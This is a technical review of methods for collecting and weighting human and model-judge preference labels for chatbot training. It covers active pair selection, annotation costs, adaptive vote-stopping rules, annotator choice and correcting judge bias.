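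Oh and colleagues trained four chatbots with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. The judges were three reward models (a small one, DeBERTa; a strong one, Skywork; and a safety-focused one, Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. In each experiment, the same judge labelled the pairs and measured how often the trained chatbot beat its starting version. Every result is an average over three runs.

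Active selection had the higher win rate in 10 of the 27 comparisons, and random selection in the other 17. Random selection won all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Training with active selection barely improved the largest chatbot in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model, which beat its starting version only 49 to 52% of the time.

The win rate could rise even as the chatbot got worse. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the chatbot eventually gave empty responses to all 16 test prompts while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average change in accuracy for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

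| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| DeBERTa | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Skywork | +0.3 ± 0.6 | +0.2 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.3 ± 0.1 | +0.8 ± 0.1 |

With Beaver and DeBERTa, active selection avoided the collapse that occurred in some random runs. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with DeBERTa. But active selection did not reliably prevent collapse. On instruction following, the same model lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. The average loss exceeded 9 points in six of the 27 comparisons with random selection and in three with active selection, a difference that a few bad runs could explain.

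One cycle of selecting data and training on it also took about 20 times as long with active selection, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

### Why the results conflict

The four studies tested quite different things.

| Study | What the rule favours | Source of the responses | Source of the labels | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large gaps predicted by a separate reward model | 30 different models | Model judge | Four benchmarks |
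| Lin and colleagues | Unexplored directions in the chatbot's gradient | The chatbot | Reward models | Average reward |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with clear predicted winners | The chatbot, or a stored dataset | Reward model, or a stored dataset | Win rates on two benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, then large gaps predicted by the chatbot | The chatbot | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate against the starting version, plus accuracy |

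The source of the responses probably matters a great deal. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent responses and some terrible ones, so a rule that selects for large quality gaps can find them. Responses from one chatbot are likely to be more alike. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest models, DRTS did substantially worse, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest nearly matched all 30. Oh and colleagues also suggest that random pairs are hard to improve on because responses from the current chatbot already make good training data.

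Another likely cause is that the methods measure the gap differently. DeltaUCB and DRTS use a separate reward model, which can identify a large gap that the chatbot has not learned. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the chatbot's own probabilities. If the chatbot already strongly favors one response and the annotator agrees, the label produces only a small update. The update is large if the annotator disagrees, but such disagreements should become rarer as the chatbot improves.

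Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for a failure in their own experiments with Muldrew and colleagues' method, which also uses the chatbot's predicted gap. The method worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, where its early advantage disappeared in later rounds. Two studies have therefore found this kind of rule unreliable. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule, so their results are not evidence against DeltaUCB or DRTS.

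Another reason the positive result in *ActiveDPO* needs an independent check is that, for question answering, Lin and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. Chatbots trained with that judge sometimes achieved win rates above 90% while losing general ability. Average reward from the same model could not reveal such a loss.

### When the extra computing pays

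Oh and colleagues argue that even a small gain from active selection would struggle to justify the extra computing. That depends on the price of a label, and all their labels came from models. Suppose a label costs $c$ with random selection, active selection adds $a$ in computing costs per label, and active selection needs a fraction $s$ fewer labels for the same result. Active selection is cheaper when

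$$(1-s)(c+a) < c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{a}{a+c}.$$

The extra 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 14 cents at an assumed price of 3 dollars an hour for the graphics processor, an NVIDIA H200. The cost per label depends on how many pairs a cycle covers. Oh and colleagues describe a cycle as including training on a newly labelled batch, which held 64 pairs, but their table gives the time in seconds "per query", which could mean a single pair. The table below shows the minimum saving in labels under both readings, using the 72-cent human label from the worked example and the 1-cent model label from Banerjee and colleagues.

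| Label | Cycle covers 64 pairs | Cycle covers one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 72 cents | 0.3% | 17% |
| Model judge, 1 cent | 18% | 93% |

If each cycle covers 64 pairs, the extra computing adds about 22 dollars to the 7,222-dollar cost of 10,000 human labels. If each cycle covers one pair, it adds about 1,430 dollars. An annotator might also have to wait nearly three minutes for each new pair, which at 20 dollars an hour would add 96 cents per label. Active learning would then have to reduce the number of labels by about 60% to break even, so a developer would need to prepare pairs in advance.

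The expense of human labels makes the computing for active selection easier to justify, but only if active selection reduces the number of labels needed. Experiments by Oh and colleagues showed no consistent reduction.

The same formula shows how much a developer could spend on the large pool of responses in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. If the method really needed only one-sixth as many labels, it would break even when the extra cost per label was five times the label's price. With human labels, the extra cost could reach $3.61 per label, or about 13 cents for each of the 28 additional responses. With 1-cent model labels, it could reach only 5 cents per label, or less than a fifth of a cent per response.

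## Deciding which examples get more annotators

A developer who collects eight votes on every pair spends as much on a pair that everyone agrees about as on one that splits people. The developer could instead start with a few votes per pair and buy more only where the vote share is still uncertain. This is useful when the developer needs the vote share for each individual pair. If an average over many pairs is enough, the money is usually better spent on new pairs.

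### Where one more vote helps most

Suppose the developer knows nothing about a pair in advance and treats every population vote share from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After $a$ votes for the first response out of $n$, the best estimate of the share is

$$m = \frac{a+1}{n+2},$$

and the variance that remains is $m(1-m)/(n+3)$. One more vote lowers that variance by an average of $m(1-m)/(n+3)^2$.

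| Votes for the first response | Estimated share | Variance | Expected reduction from one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No votes yet | 50% | 0.083 | 0.0278 |
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 0.056 | 0.0139 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.036 | 0.0051 |
| 4 of 4 | 83% | 0.020 | 0.0028 |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

A fifth vote reduces the variance 1.8 times as much on the split pair as on the unanimous one. But the pair with 50 of 100 votes is just as split, and another vote there barely reduces the variance, because the developer already knows that people divide evenly. Extra votes should therefore go to pairs where the share of people who prefer each response is still uncertain, and these are not always the pairs people disagree on.

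A reward model can also supply the starting estimate. Suppose it predicts from similar pairs that about 75% of people prefer the first response, with as much certainty as if five of six annotators had already voted for it. The first real vote on that pair is then worth about a twelfth of the first vote on a pair with no prior information. Expected information gain is also lower when the starting estimate is more certain.

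The possible saving is smaller than one might expect. If the developer knew every true share $p$ in advance, giving each pair votes in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ would minimize the average squared error. An evenly split pair would then get only 1.7 times as many votes as a pair with 90% agreement. The table assumes that 20% of pairs split evenly, that the rest have the level of agreement shown, and that the budget allows an average of eight votes per pair.

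| Agreement on the other 80% | Votes on each of those pairs | Votes on each split pair | Saving over equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.1 | 11.8 | 5% |
| 95% | 6.4 | 14.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 4.4 | 22.3 | 44% |

Real savings would be lower, because the developer has to use some votes to find out which pairs people disagree on. Adaptive voting is therefore worthwhile mainly when people are nearly unanimous on most pairs. It can save more when the developer wants only the majority's choice, since a few votes are often enough to identify it.

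### Stopping rules

There are three common ways to decide when a pair has enough votes:

- collect a fixed number;
- continue until $n$ annotators agree, so that with $n=3$ a two-way choice takes between three and five votes;
- continue until the entropy of the votes falls below a threshold, or the pair reaches a maximum number of votes.

Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, simulated all three rules on the task of judging whether a news interview host paraphrased the guest. People often disagree about this. When a guest said that maybe the money would help and the host replied that it couldn't hurt, 9 of 20 annotators called the reply a paraphrase. Wegmann and colleagues collected 20 or 21 votes on each of 100 exchanges, then checked how well each rule would have done with fewer votes.

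They wanted a rule that used no more than eight annotators on average, matched the majority of all the votes at least 90% of the time and gave reliable labels. Adaptive rules were more cost-effective than a fixed number of votes. The rule they chose starts with three votes and adds more until their entropy is below 0.8 bits or there are 15 votes. It stops before 15 only if the votes are split 3–0, 4–1, 7–2 or 10–3. It needed about 6.8 annotators per exchange.

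They then used this rule to collect new data, which took an average of 5.7 votes on randomly chosen exchanges, most of which contained no paraphrase, and 7.5 on a set selected to contain many. At 72 cents a vote, 6.8 votes would cost about $4.90 per pair. This is a large saving compared with about $14.40 for a full panel of 20 annotators, but still nearly seven times the price of a single vote.

The entropy rule suits the goal of finding the majority, but it wastes votes when the goal is to measure vote shares. Entropy stays high on a pair that really does divide people, so the developer keeps collecting votes up to the maximum. A developer could instead stop when the standard deviation of the estimated share falls below a target. With a uniform prior and a target of 0.15, a unanimous pair would stop after four votes, and one that splits 5–4 would stop after nine.

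Adaptive rules also require annotators to be available when a pair turns out to need them. Only 49% of the people who finished Wegmann and colleagues' 15-minute training passed it. Among those recruited for the first 100 exchanges, people who joined later took longer over the training and failed more of its checks, and the researchers could not identify why. For the later data, the researchers recruited everyone at once. If a developer recruits annotators only as they are needed, contested pairs may get different kinds of annotators from clear ones.

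### How early stopping distorts the vote share

Stopping when people agree makes agreement look more common than it is. Suppose 75% of the population prefers the first response and the developer uses the entropy rule above. The first three votes are unanimous 44% of the time, and the developer then stops collecting votes and records a share of 100% or, occasionally, 0%. On average, the recorded share is 83%.

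On an evenly split pair, the errors in the two directions cancel, so the average recorded share is correct, but individual records often lose the disagreement. The rule ends with at least 80% of annotators on one side 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a fixed ten votes, which would cost about the same. Wegmann and colleagues judged the rules by majority labels and reliability, which would not reveal this distortion.

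One remedy is to train on the separate votes instead of the recorded shares. Under the entropy rule, a pair with a true share of 75% collects an average of 6.76 votes, of which 5.07, or exactly 75%, favour the first response. Separate votes and vote shares are interchangeable in training when every pair has the same number of votes, but not when the number depends on the results. The drawback is that a pair with 15 votes then has five times as much influence as a pair with three.

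Another remedy is to use the estimate $m$ from the formula above as the soft label, which gives 80% instead of 100% after three unanimous votes. These estimates are right on average, whatever rule the developer uses to stop collecting votes, as long as the prior matches the real distribution of shares. If nearly every pair is one-sided, a uniform prior would pull the labels too far towards 50%.

### Active learning that accepts disagreement

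Stopping rules use only the votes on one pair. Active learning can also use what the model has learned from other examples. In *Which Examples Should Be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) present a selection method that aims to align the model's uncertainty with the annotators'. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, report that this method improved on training without active selection. Their own method also chooses which annotator to ask about each text.

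Wang and Plank's model shares most of its layers across annotators but has a separate output to predict each annotator's label. Entropy can therefore be calculated for the group's combined prediction or for each individual's. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that each of three annotators will call a post hateful, and a 5% probability for each of three others. The combined prediction is 50%, so the group entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. The entropy for each individual is only 0.29 bits, because the model can already predict each person's label with high confidence. A rule that selects posts with high group entropy would choose this one, although the model would learn little from its labels.

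Wang and Plank tested five selection rules on two hate speech datasets, using stored labels instead of live annotators. One dataset contains 1,120 tweets about Brexit, all labeled by the same six people. The other contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three people from a pool of 18. Despite the weakness shown in the example, group entropy worked well on both datasets, while individual entropy worked well only on the Gab posts.

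Wang and Plank report saving up to 70% of the labels, since performance levelled off after the model had seen about 30% of them. In their example, the model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy for rare categories) of 52.3, against 55.8 with all the labels. They compare against the full dataset, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving came from choosing labels well. Random selection was slightly better than group entropy at predicting disagreement on the tweets, and on the Gab posts no rule was clearly better at predicting the majority label. Much of the saving may have been possible because the datasets had more labels than the model needed.

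van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separate the two choices. Their method first selects a text, either at random or because the model is uncertain about it, and then selects one person to label it. They compared four ways of choosing that person:

- at random;
- the annotator who has most often used the rarest label so far;
- the annotator whose previous texts are least like this one;
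- the annotator who differs most from the others available, judging by the texts and labels in their record.

Their most informative test used 990 conversations from DICES, with an average of 73 ratings each. Every round of labelling was large enough to cover all the training conversations, so the test in effect compared only the ways of choosing annotators. The table shows how far the trained model's predictions were from people's ratings (the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better). The savings are apparently relative to training on every available label.

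| Who labels each conversation | Distance from everyone's ratings | Distance from the worst-served annotators | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone available | 0.112 | 0.425 | 0.1% |
| Random annotator | 0.100 | 0.453 | 36.8% |
| Most frequent user of the rarest label | 0.101 | 0.450 | 32.7% |
| Least familiar with similar texts | 0.103 | 0.447 | 35.5% |
| Most different from the others | 0.142 | 0.370 | 30.0% |

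Choosing the annotator at random gave the largest saving and the closest match to the overall ratings. Choosing the most unusual annotator produced a model that worked better for the worst-served people but was much worse at predicting how the whole group divided. The developer has to decide whether serving those people or predicting the group's division matters more.

The savings varied widely on the other datasets. Choosing annotators saved at most 5.6% on judgments of whether tweets expressed care, which had about four labels per tweet. On judgments of whether comments dehumanised people, it saved 50 to 62.5% with random texts but only 7.8% with texts the model was uncertain about. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on a large and diverse pool of annotators. The savings are probably also noisy, because the researchers kept the version of the model that did best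 on validation data, which could easily have come a few rounds earlier or later.

### Methods that look for one correct label

Other methods direct extra votes on the assumption that each example has a right answer. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, decide whether to label a new example or ask someone else about an old one. Their score for an example estimates how likely its current consensus label is to be correct, and the method buys labels for the examples with the lowest scores. With two possible labels, the score is a weighted average of:

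- the model's probability for the consensus label;
- 0.5, which keeps the score low when there are few votes;
- one number for each annotator, such as 0.8 if they chose the consensus label and 0.2 if they didn't.

With equal weights, a new example scores 0.70 if the model is 90% sure of its label. If one annotator then agrees with the model, the score rises to 0.73, so a new example that scores 0.70 would come first. This works well when disagreement comes from mistakes. In tests on CIFAR-10H photographs and on robot-navigation data with simulated annotators, ActiveLab trained more accurate classifiers than the usual selection rules did. In the simulation, allowing repeat labels never hurt, and it became essential once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

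ActiveLab handles real disagreement poorly. If votes split evenly and the model predicts 50%, the score is 0.5 whether there are four votes or a hundred. That is the lowest score possible with two labels, so ActiveLab would keep requesting votes on a pair whose vote share the developer already knows. Goh and Mueller intended the method to give lower priority to examples that remain difficult after many labels, but the formula does not do this when votes split evenly between two labels.

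The weights are also a problem because they depend on how often each annotator agrees with the others. On pairs like the Pell Grant one, each of the six high-income annotators agrees with five of the other seven people (71%), while each of the two low-income annotators agrees with only one (14%). ActiveLab would treat the low-income annotators as unreliable, and the final label would show only that the first response won.

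*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann et al., 2025) goes further by cancelling votes that are likely to disagree with the majority. The data came from a professional platform where 94 annotators gave about a million answers to simple questions about street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being. About 4% of answers differed from the majority. A statistical model predicted these from the ambiguity of the image, the annotator's record and how long the annotator had been working without a break. In a simulation, the method cancelled over 35% of repeat votes and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

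This is sensible for street scenes, where an annotator who labels a person on a poster as a pedestrian is wrong. With preferences, the same method would selectively remove dissent. In the Pell Grant example, it could cancel the two low-income votes after three high-income annotators had chosen the first response, and the recorded share would rise from 75% to 100%. The majority label would stay the same, so the usual measure of quality would not fall. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers may contain useful information, but they measure success only by the majority label.

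### Predicting disagreement before anyone votes

A developer that could predict which pairs would divide people could assign extra annotators to them from the start instead of waiting for several rounds of votes. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested whether a small neural network could predict disagreement from the text alone. It used three datasets in which people rated how offensive, hateful or toxic a comment was.

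The correlation between predicted and actual variance in the ratings was about 0.3 to 0.45. Most comments in two of the datasets had only four or five ratings, so the measured variance was noisy, and even a perfect prediction could not have matched it exactly. Using the full rating scale helped surprisingly little. A network trained on ratings reduced to two categories reached correlations of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29, compared with 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31 for the best alternatives.

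Zhang and Çöltekin also measured how strongly opinions were opposed. If $P_{\text{low}}$, $P_{\text{mid}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$ are the shares of ratings at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, their index is

$$2\min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}})\,(1-P_{\text{mid}}).$$

The index equals 1 when half the annotators choose each end, and 0 when either end gets no votes. For comments with an index near 1, the networks typically predicted about 0.4. Such comments were rare in the training data, and how annotators split may depend on their beliefs and experience, which the comment's text does not contain.

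A developer who relied on these predictions would therefore assign too few annotators to the comments that divide people most sharply. A correlation of 0.4 is high enough to prioritize pairs for a second vote, but too low to justify stopping at one vote for any pair. Collecting a few votes on each pair in a random sample would show what disagreement the predictions miss.

None of the experiments so far in this section used preference pairs, so the savings may not carry over to preference labeling. The closest are the paraphrase study, in which annotators read two texts together, and DICES, which contains chatbot conversations. In both, people classified what they read instead of choosing between two responses.

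### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

Methods designed for preference pairs usually choose annotators for their expertise. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard approach, which gives each annotator $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(\beta_j d).$$

A reliable annotator nearly always picks the response with the higher score, and an annotator with $\beta_j=0$ chooses at random. Under this model, one vote gives $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$ units of information about the lead $d$, where $p$ is the annotator's probability of choosing the first response.

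| Lead | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

On a near-tie, one vote from the most reliable annotator is as informative as four from the average one. On a clearer pair, the most reliable annotator's answer is so predictable that it reveals less than the average annotator's. More reliable annotators should therefore judge the close pairs, which is a reason to choose the pair and the annotator together. The survey describes dual active learning, a method that does this with D-optimal design. The method also lets reliability depend on the kind of prompt, since a good judge of code may be a poor judge of medical advice.

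The formula assumes that all annotators share one set of scores and differ only in how accurately they follow it, so someone with different values looks like someone who makes mistakes. Suppose an annotator from a low-income family sides with the majority on half the pairs and firmly opposes it on the rest. The fitted $\beta$ would be close to zero, so their votes would appear uninformative and the selection rule would stop collecting them. The model would then be even less likely to learn what that person prefers.

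Asking people about the same pair twice can help separate the two cases, as it does for split votes. But the developer first has to decide whose preferences to estimate. The survey lists possible targets including an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup and those of each individual. Expertise is the right criterion for judging whether a medical answer is correct, since the public's vote share on that has little value, but not for judging how a chatbot should discuss religion or which kinds of financial aid it should mention first.

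When the target is a population's preferences, choosing annotators by group can save more votes than any of the stopping rules. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 95% of high-income people prefer the first response and 95% of low-income people prefer the second. With eight annotators drawn at random, the vote share has a standard error of 0.16, partly because the sample may contain too many people from one group. Recruiting six high-income and two low-income annotators reduces the standard error to 0.08. Random sampling would need about 34 votes to reach the same precision.

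The developer could also recruit four people from each group, so that the low-income group has more than two votes. The raw share would then be about 50%, and the developer would have to weight the groups 75 to 25 to recover the population's share of about 73%. These methods depend on knowing which groups disagree about a pair. Income matters for a question about paying for college, but income quotas would probably not improve the estimate for a question about Python.

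## Combining human labels with labels from language models

A model judge can label a pair for about a cent, compared with 72 cents for a person in the worked example. A developer could therefore have a judge label every pair and pay people only where their answers add the most. One procedure is:

1. Have the judge label every pair twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time.
2. Have people label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's answers.
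3. Compare the two sets of labels to measure the judge's bias, both overall and on particular kinds of pair, such as those where one response is much longer.
4. Send people the pairs on which the judge was unsure or changed its answer, along with the kinds of pair it often gets wrong.
5. Train on the human labels where they exist and on the judge's labels elsewhere.

The random sample is useful even though people will agree with the judge on most of it, because it can reveal errors on pairs where the judge is confident. Human labels on the doubtful pairs alone would not reveal those errors.

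### Correcting an average of model labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new chatbot to the old one on 10,000 pairs of responses. A language model judge picks the new chatbot's response in 60% of the pairs. People then label a random 500 of the pairs.

| | People prefer new | People prefer old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 245 | 65 | 310 |
| Judge prefers old | 35 | 155 | 190 |
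| Total | 280 | 220 | 500 |

On these 500 pairs, the judge prefers the new chatbot 62% of the time and people prefer it 56%. The judge overstates the new chatbot's popularity by 6 points, so we subtract 6 from the judge's 60% on all 10,000 pairs to get a corrected estimate of 54%. This is below the 56% from the human labels alone because the judge prefers the new chatbot more often on the sample than on all the pairs, which suggests that the sample happened to favour it slightly.

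The correction removes the bias but adds little precision in this example. It lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.9, which the developer could also achieve with about 120 more human labels. Those would cost $86, less than the $100 for 10,000 judge labels. The judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs. If it agreed on 90%, with the same bias, combining its labels with the 500 human labels would give the same precision as nearly 1,190 human labels alone, at 46% lower cost.

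A developer can get more from a mediocre judge by giving its labels less weight. The general estimate is

$$\bar y + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the human average on the sample and the two $\bar g$ terms are the judge's averages on all the pairs and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the 54% above. The best value for this example is about 0.6, which gives 54.8% with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 500 human labels are then worth about 750, and the total cost is 15% lower than with human labels alone.

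In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested both kinds of correction with three language models on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They estimated how the share of texts in a category, such as hate speech, differed between sources. On the comments and the protest reports, giving full weight to each model's chosen category produced larger errors than using the human labels alone. When they used the human sample to decide how much weight to give the model, the errors were smaller than with human labels alone in every case.

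Correction can also increase error. On the protest reports, the uncorrected model labels were more accurate than any corrected estimate, because the models had little bias and the correction added noise from a sample of 450 human labels. On the news sentences, however, correction reduced the error of one model's probabilities from 16.8 percentage points to 11.3. A developer without human labels could not tell whether correction would help.

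Human labels on pairs where the judge is unsure can contribute to the same estimate if the developer weights them correctly. If people label half of those pairs and 2% of the rest, each label from the rest has to count 25 times as much. No weighting can correct for the judge's errors on the pairs where it is confident if people label none of them.

### Choosing between true scores and preferences

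*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which people can give two types of label. Two models each predict a score for an item, such as how polite a message is. A person can either supply the true score or say which prediction is closer to it, and the comparison is cheaper.

The Preference-Calibrated Active Learning method starts with a small batch of items that have true scores and uses them to estimate how much each type of label would reduce the variance of the final result. For every other item, it then sets the probabilities of buying a true score, a preference or nothing to make the variance as low as the budget allows.

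In a simpler version, the same probabilities apply to every item. Some of the budget should then go to preferences if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a true score}}{\text{cost of a preference}} > \frac{\text{information added by a true score}}{\text{information added by a preference}}.$$

If a preference adds a fifth as much information as a true score, it is worth buying some preferences whenever a true score costs more than five times as much as a preference. But the developer always needs some true scores. Suppose the models predict 15 and 18 on a 25-point scale and a person says that 15 is closer. The true score could be 16 or 3. If both models always guess too high, the developer cannot tell from preferences alone by how much. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of true scores falls to zero, provided that true scores contain information that preferences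 lack.

The experiment used 5,512 requests posted on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia to estimate how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 made the predictions. For the same budget, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true scores, and its 90% intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time.

The tests used a formula, rather than people, to determine which prediction was closer to the true score, which was a stored average of five people's ratings. The preferences therefore contained no mistakes. The tests also assumed that a true score costs 20 to 200 times as much as a preference, but the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took only two and a half times as long to score a document as to compare two. If costs followed that ratio, a preference would have to add at least 40% as much information as a true score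 to be worth collecting instead.

This method fits chatbot preferences poorly because it assumes that the true score exactly determines each preference. In the Pell Grant example, the closest thing to a true score is the vote share from a large panel, and that share does not determine how any one person votes.

### Mixing self-generated and expert labels

A corrected average doesn't fix the labels on individual pairs, which a developer needs for training. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, have a chatbot label most of its own responses and send an expert the ones it has probably labelled wrongly. Each round of their method, CoAct, works as follows:

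1. The chatbot answers each problem eight times.
2. A response with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one.
3. The pair counts as reliable if the most common answer appears often enough. A threshold of four or five times out of eight worked best.
4. An expert checks 300 pairs. Some have the least consistent answers. Others look reliable but come from problems unlike those the chatbot has already solved correctly.
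5. The chatbot writes new problems modelled on ones where the expert confirmed its answer, then labels its responses to them in the same way.
6. A modified form of DPO trains the chatbot on the expert's labels and the remaining reliable pairs.

Checking some pairs that look reliable is meant to catch the chatbot's consistent mistakes. This worked well in the fourth round with Llama 3 8B, where the expert found wrong labels on 83 to 87% of the pairs chosen for being unlike solved problems.

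Xu and colleagues compared CoAct with random selection and three active learning methods that used the same number of expert labels. The table shows accuracy after four rounds on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct).

| Chatbot and test | Before training | Random selection | Best active method | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
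| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

CoAct did best on every test. Xu and colleagues report that it beat the strongest alternative by 4 to 8 points, but their results show a lead of 0.3 to 4.8 points, averaging 2.2.

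CoAct's advantage seems to come from the extra training data. When Xu and colleagues removed the self-labelled pairs and the new problems, Llama's scores fell to 36.4%, 12.0% and 13.5%, all below the best active method. CoAct's rule for choosing what the expert labels was therefore no better for training than existing rules.

The expert was GPT-5, which had the correct answers for reference. GPT-5 without those answers gave similar results. Every problem had one right answer, and the method relies on counting identical answers, so it would be hard to apply to advice or writing. A chatbot that left out the Pell Grant in all eight answers about paying for college could look consistent, so an annotator might never see the omission.

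Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to mix the two kinds of label. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the self-generated labels are wrong, the guarantee they prove improves as if each self-generated label were worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of an expert label. At an error rate of 20%, that is 0.36 of an expert label, which would be good value at a cent per label. However, the proof assumes that the errors are random, and a model judge's errors often follow a pattern.

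### When selection exposes the judge's bias

Suppose a judge favours long responses, and a developer wants to learn how much people value accuracy. If the more accurate response is the longer one in half the pairs, the judge's bias helps accurate responses as often as it hurts them. But if a selection rule chooses pairs in which the more accurate response is longer 80% of the time, the judge's preference for length will look like a preference for accuracy.

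Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take this into account when they choose pairs. They assume that people's lead for a pair is $\theta^\top\Delta$, as in D-optimal design, and that the judge's lead is

$$\theta^\top\Delta + a^\top W,$$

where $W$ describes the differences that the judge treats differently from people, and $a$ measures how strongly it does so. The developer has to estimate $\theta$ and $a$ together. With one feature of each kind, the information left about $\theta$ is

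$$A - \frac{C^2}{D},$$

where $A$ is the usual information about $\theta$, $D$ is the information about $a$, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. The table applies this to 100 pairs that the judge finds evenly matched, whose responses differ by one unit in accuracy and one in length.

| Pairs where the more accurate response is longer | Usual information, $A$ | Overlap, $C$ | Information left |
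|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 80% | 25 | 15 | 16 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A rule based only on $A$ would rate these three batches as equally good. In the last batch, human labels can separate accuracy from length because they don't contain the judge's bias, but judge labels can't, however many are collected. Du and colleagues choose the pairs with the most information left after this discount, giving extra weight to the parts of the reward that would most affect the chatbot's behaviour.

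Du and colleagues used 17 model judges to test the method on stored votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. They varied the budget from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. "Regret" in the table measures how far a chatbot guided by the learned scores would fall short of one guided by a reference model fitted to human votes. They calculated it without training a chatbot.

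| Labels added | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge labels, random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' method without the discount | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Du and colleagues' method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The discount reduced regret by 29%, but it raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The full method improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point compared with adding no labels. Choosing the pairs with the highest entropy did worse than adding no labels.

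The budgets also leave out the cost of learning about the judges' biases, which took 8,575 earlier comparisons labeled by both humans and judges. At 72 cents each, the human labels would cost about $6,200, compared with $370 for the largest human budget in the test.

Without enough of this earlier data, the discount can backfire, because a wrong description of the bias steers selection towards the wrong pairs. Du and colleagues show that the expected regret is approximately

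$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C_P}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of new judge labels and $m$ is the amount of earlier data about the bias. The discount lowers $\Phi$ but can raise $C_P$. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 new human labels, the method did worse with the discount than without it when $m$ was small. The two versions were about equal when $m$ was 960, and the discount helped when $m$ was 1,920. A developer who is just starting to use a judge may therefore do better with a simpler rule.

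### Predicting how people divide

Language models that can pick the more popular response may still estimate its vote share poorly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models with 8 to 671 billion parameters the annotation guidelines and asked them what proportion of annotators would choose a given label. They used chatbot preferences from HelpSteer2 and datasets on hate speech and emotion.

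The table shows the average error in the predicted share, in percentage points. On "divided items", between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The chat models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning models, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, had extra training on problems with verifiable answers. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares.

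| Task | Chat models, random items | Chat models, divided items | Reasoning models, divided items | Trained on vote shares, divided items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 25 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| Hate speech | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Positive emotion | 23 | 24 | 26 | 15 |
| Negative emotion | 25 | 22 | 26 | 15 |
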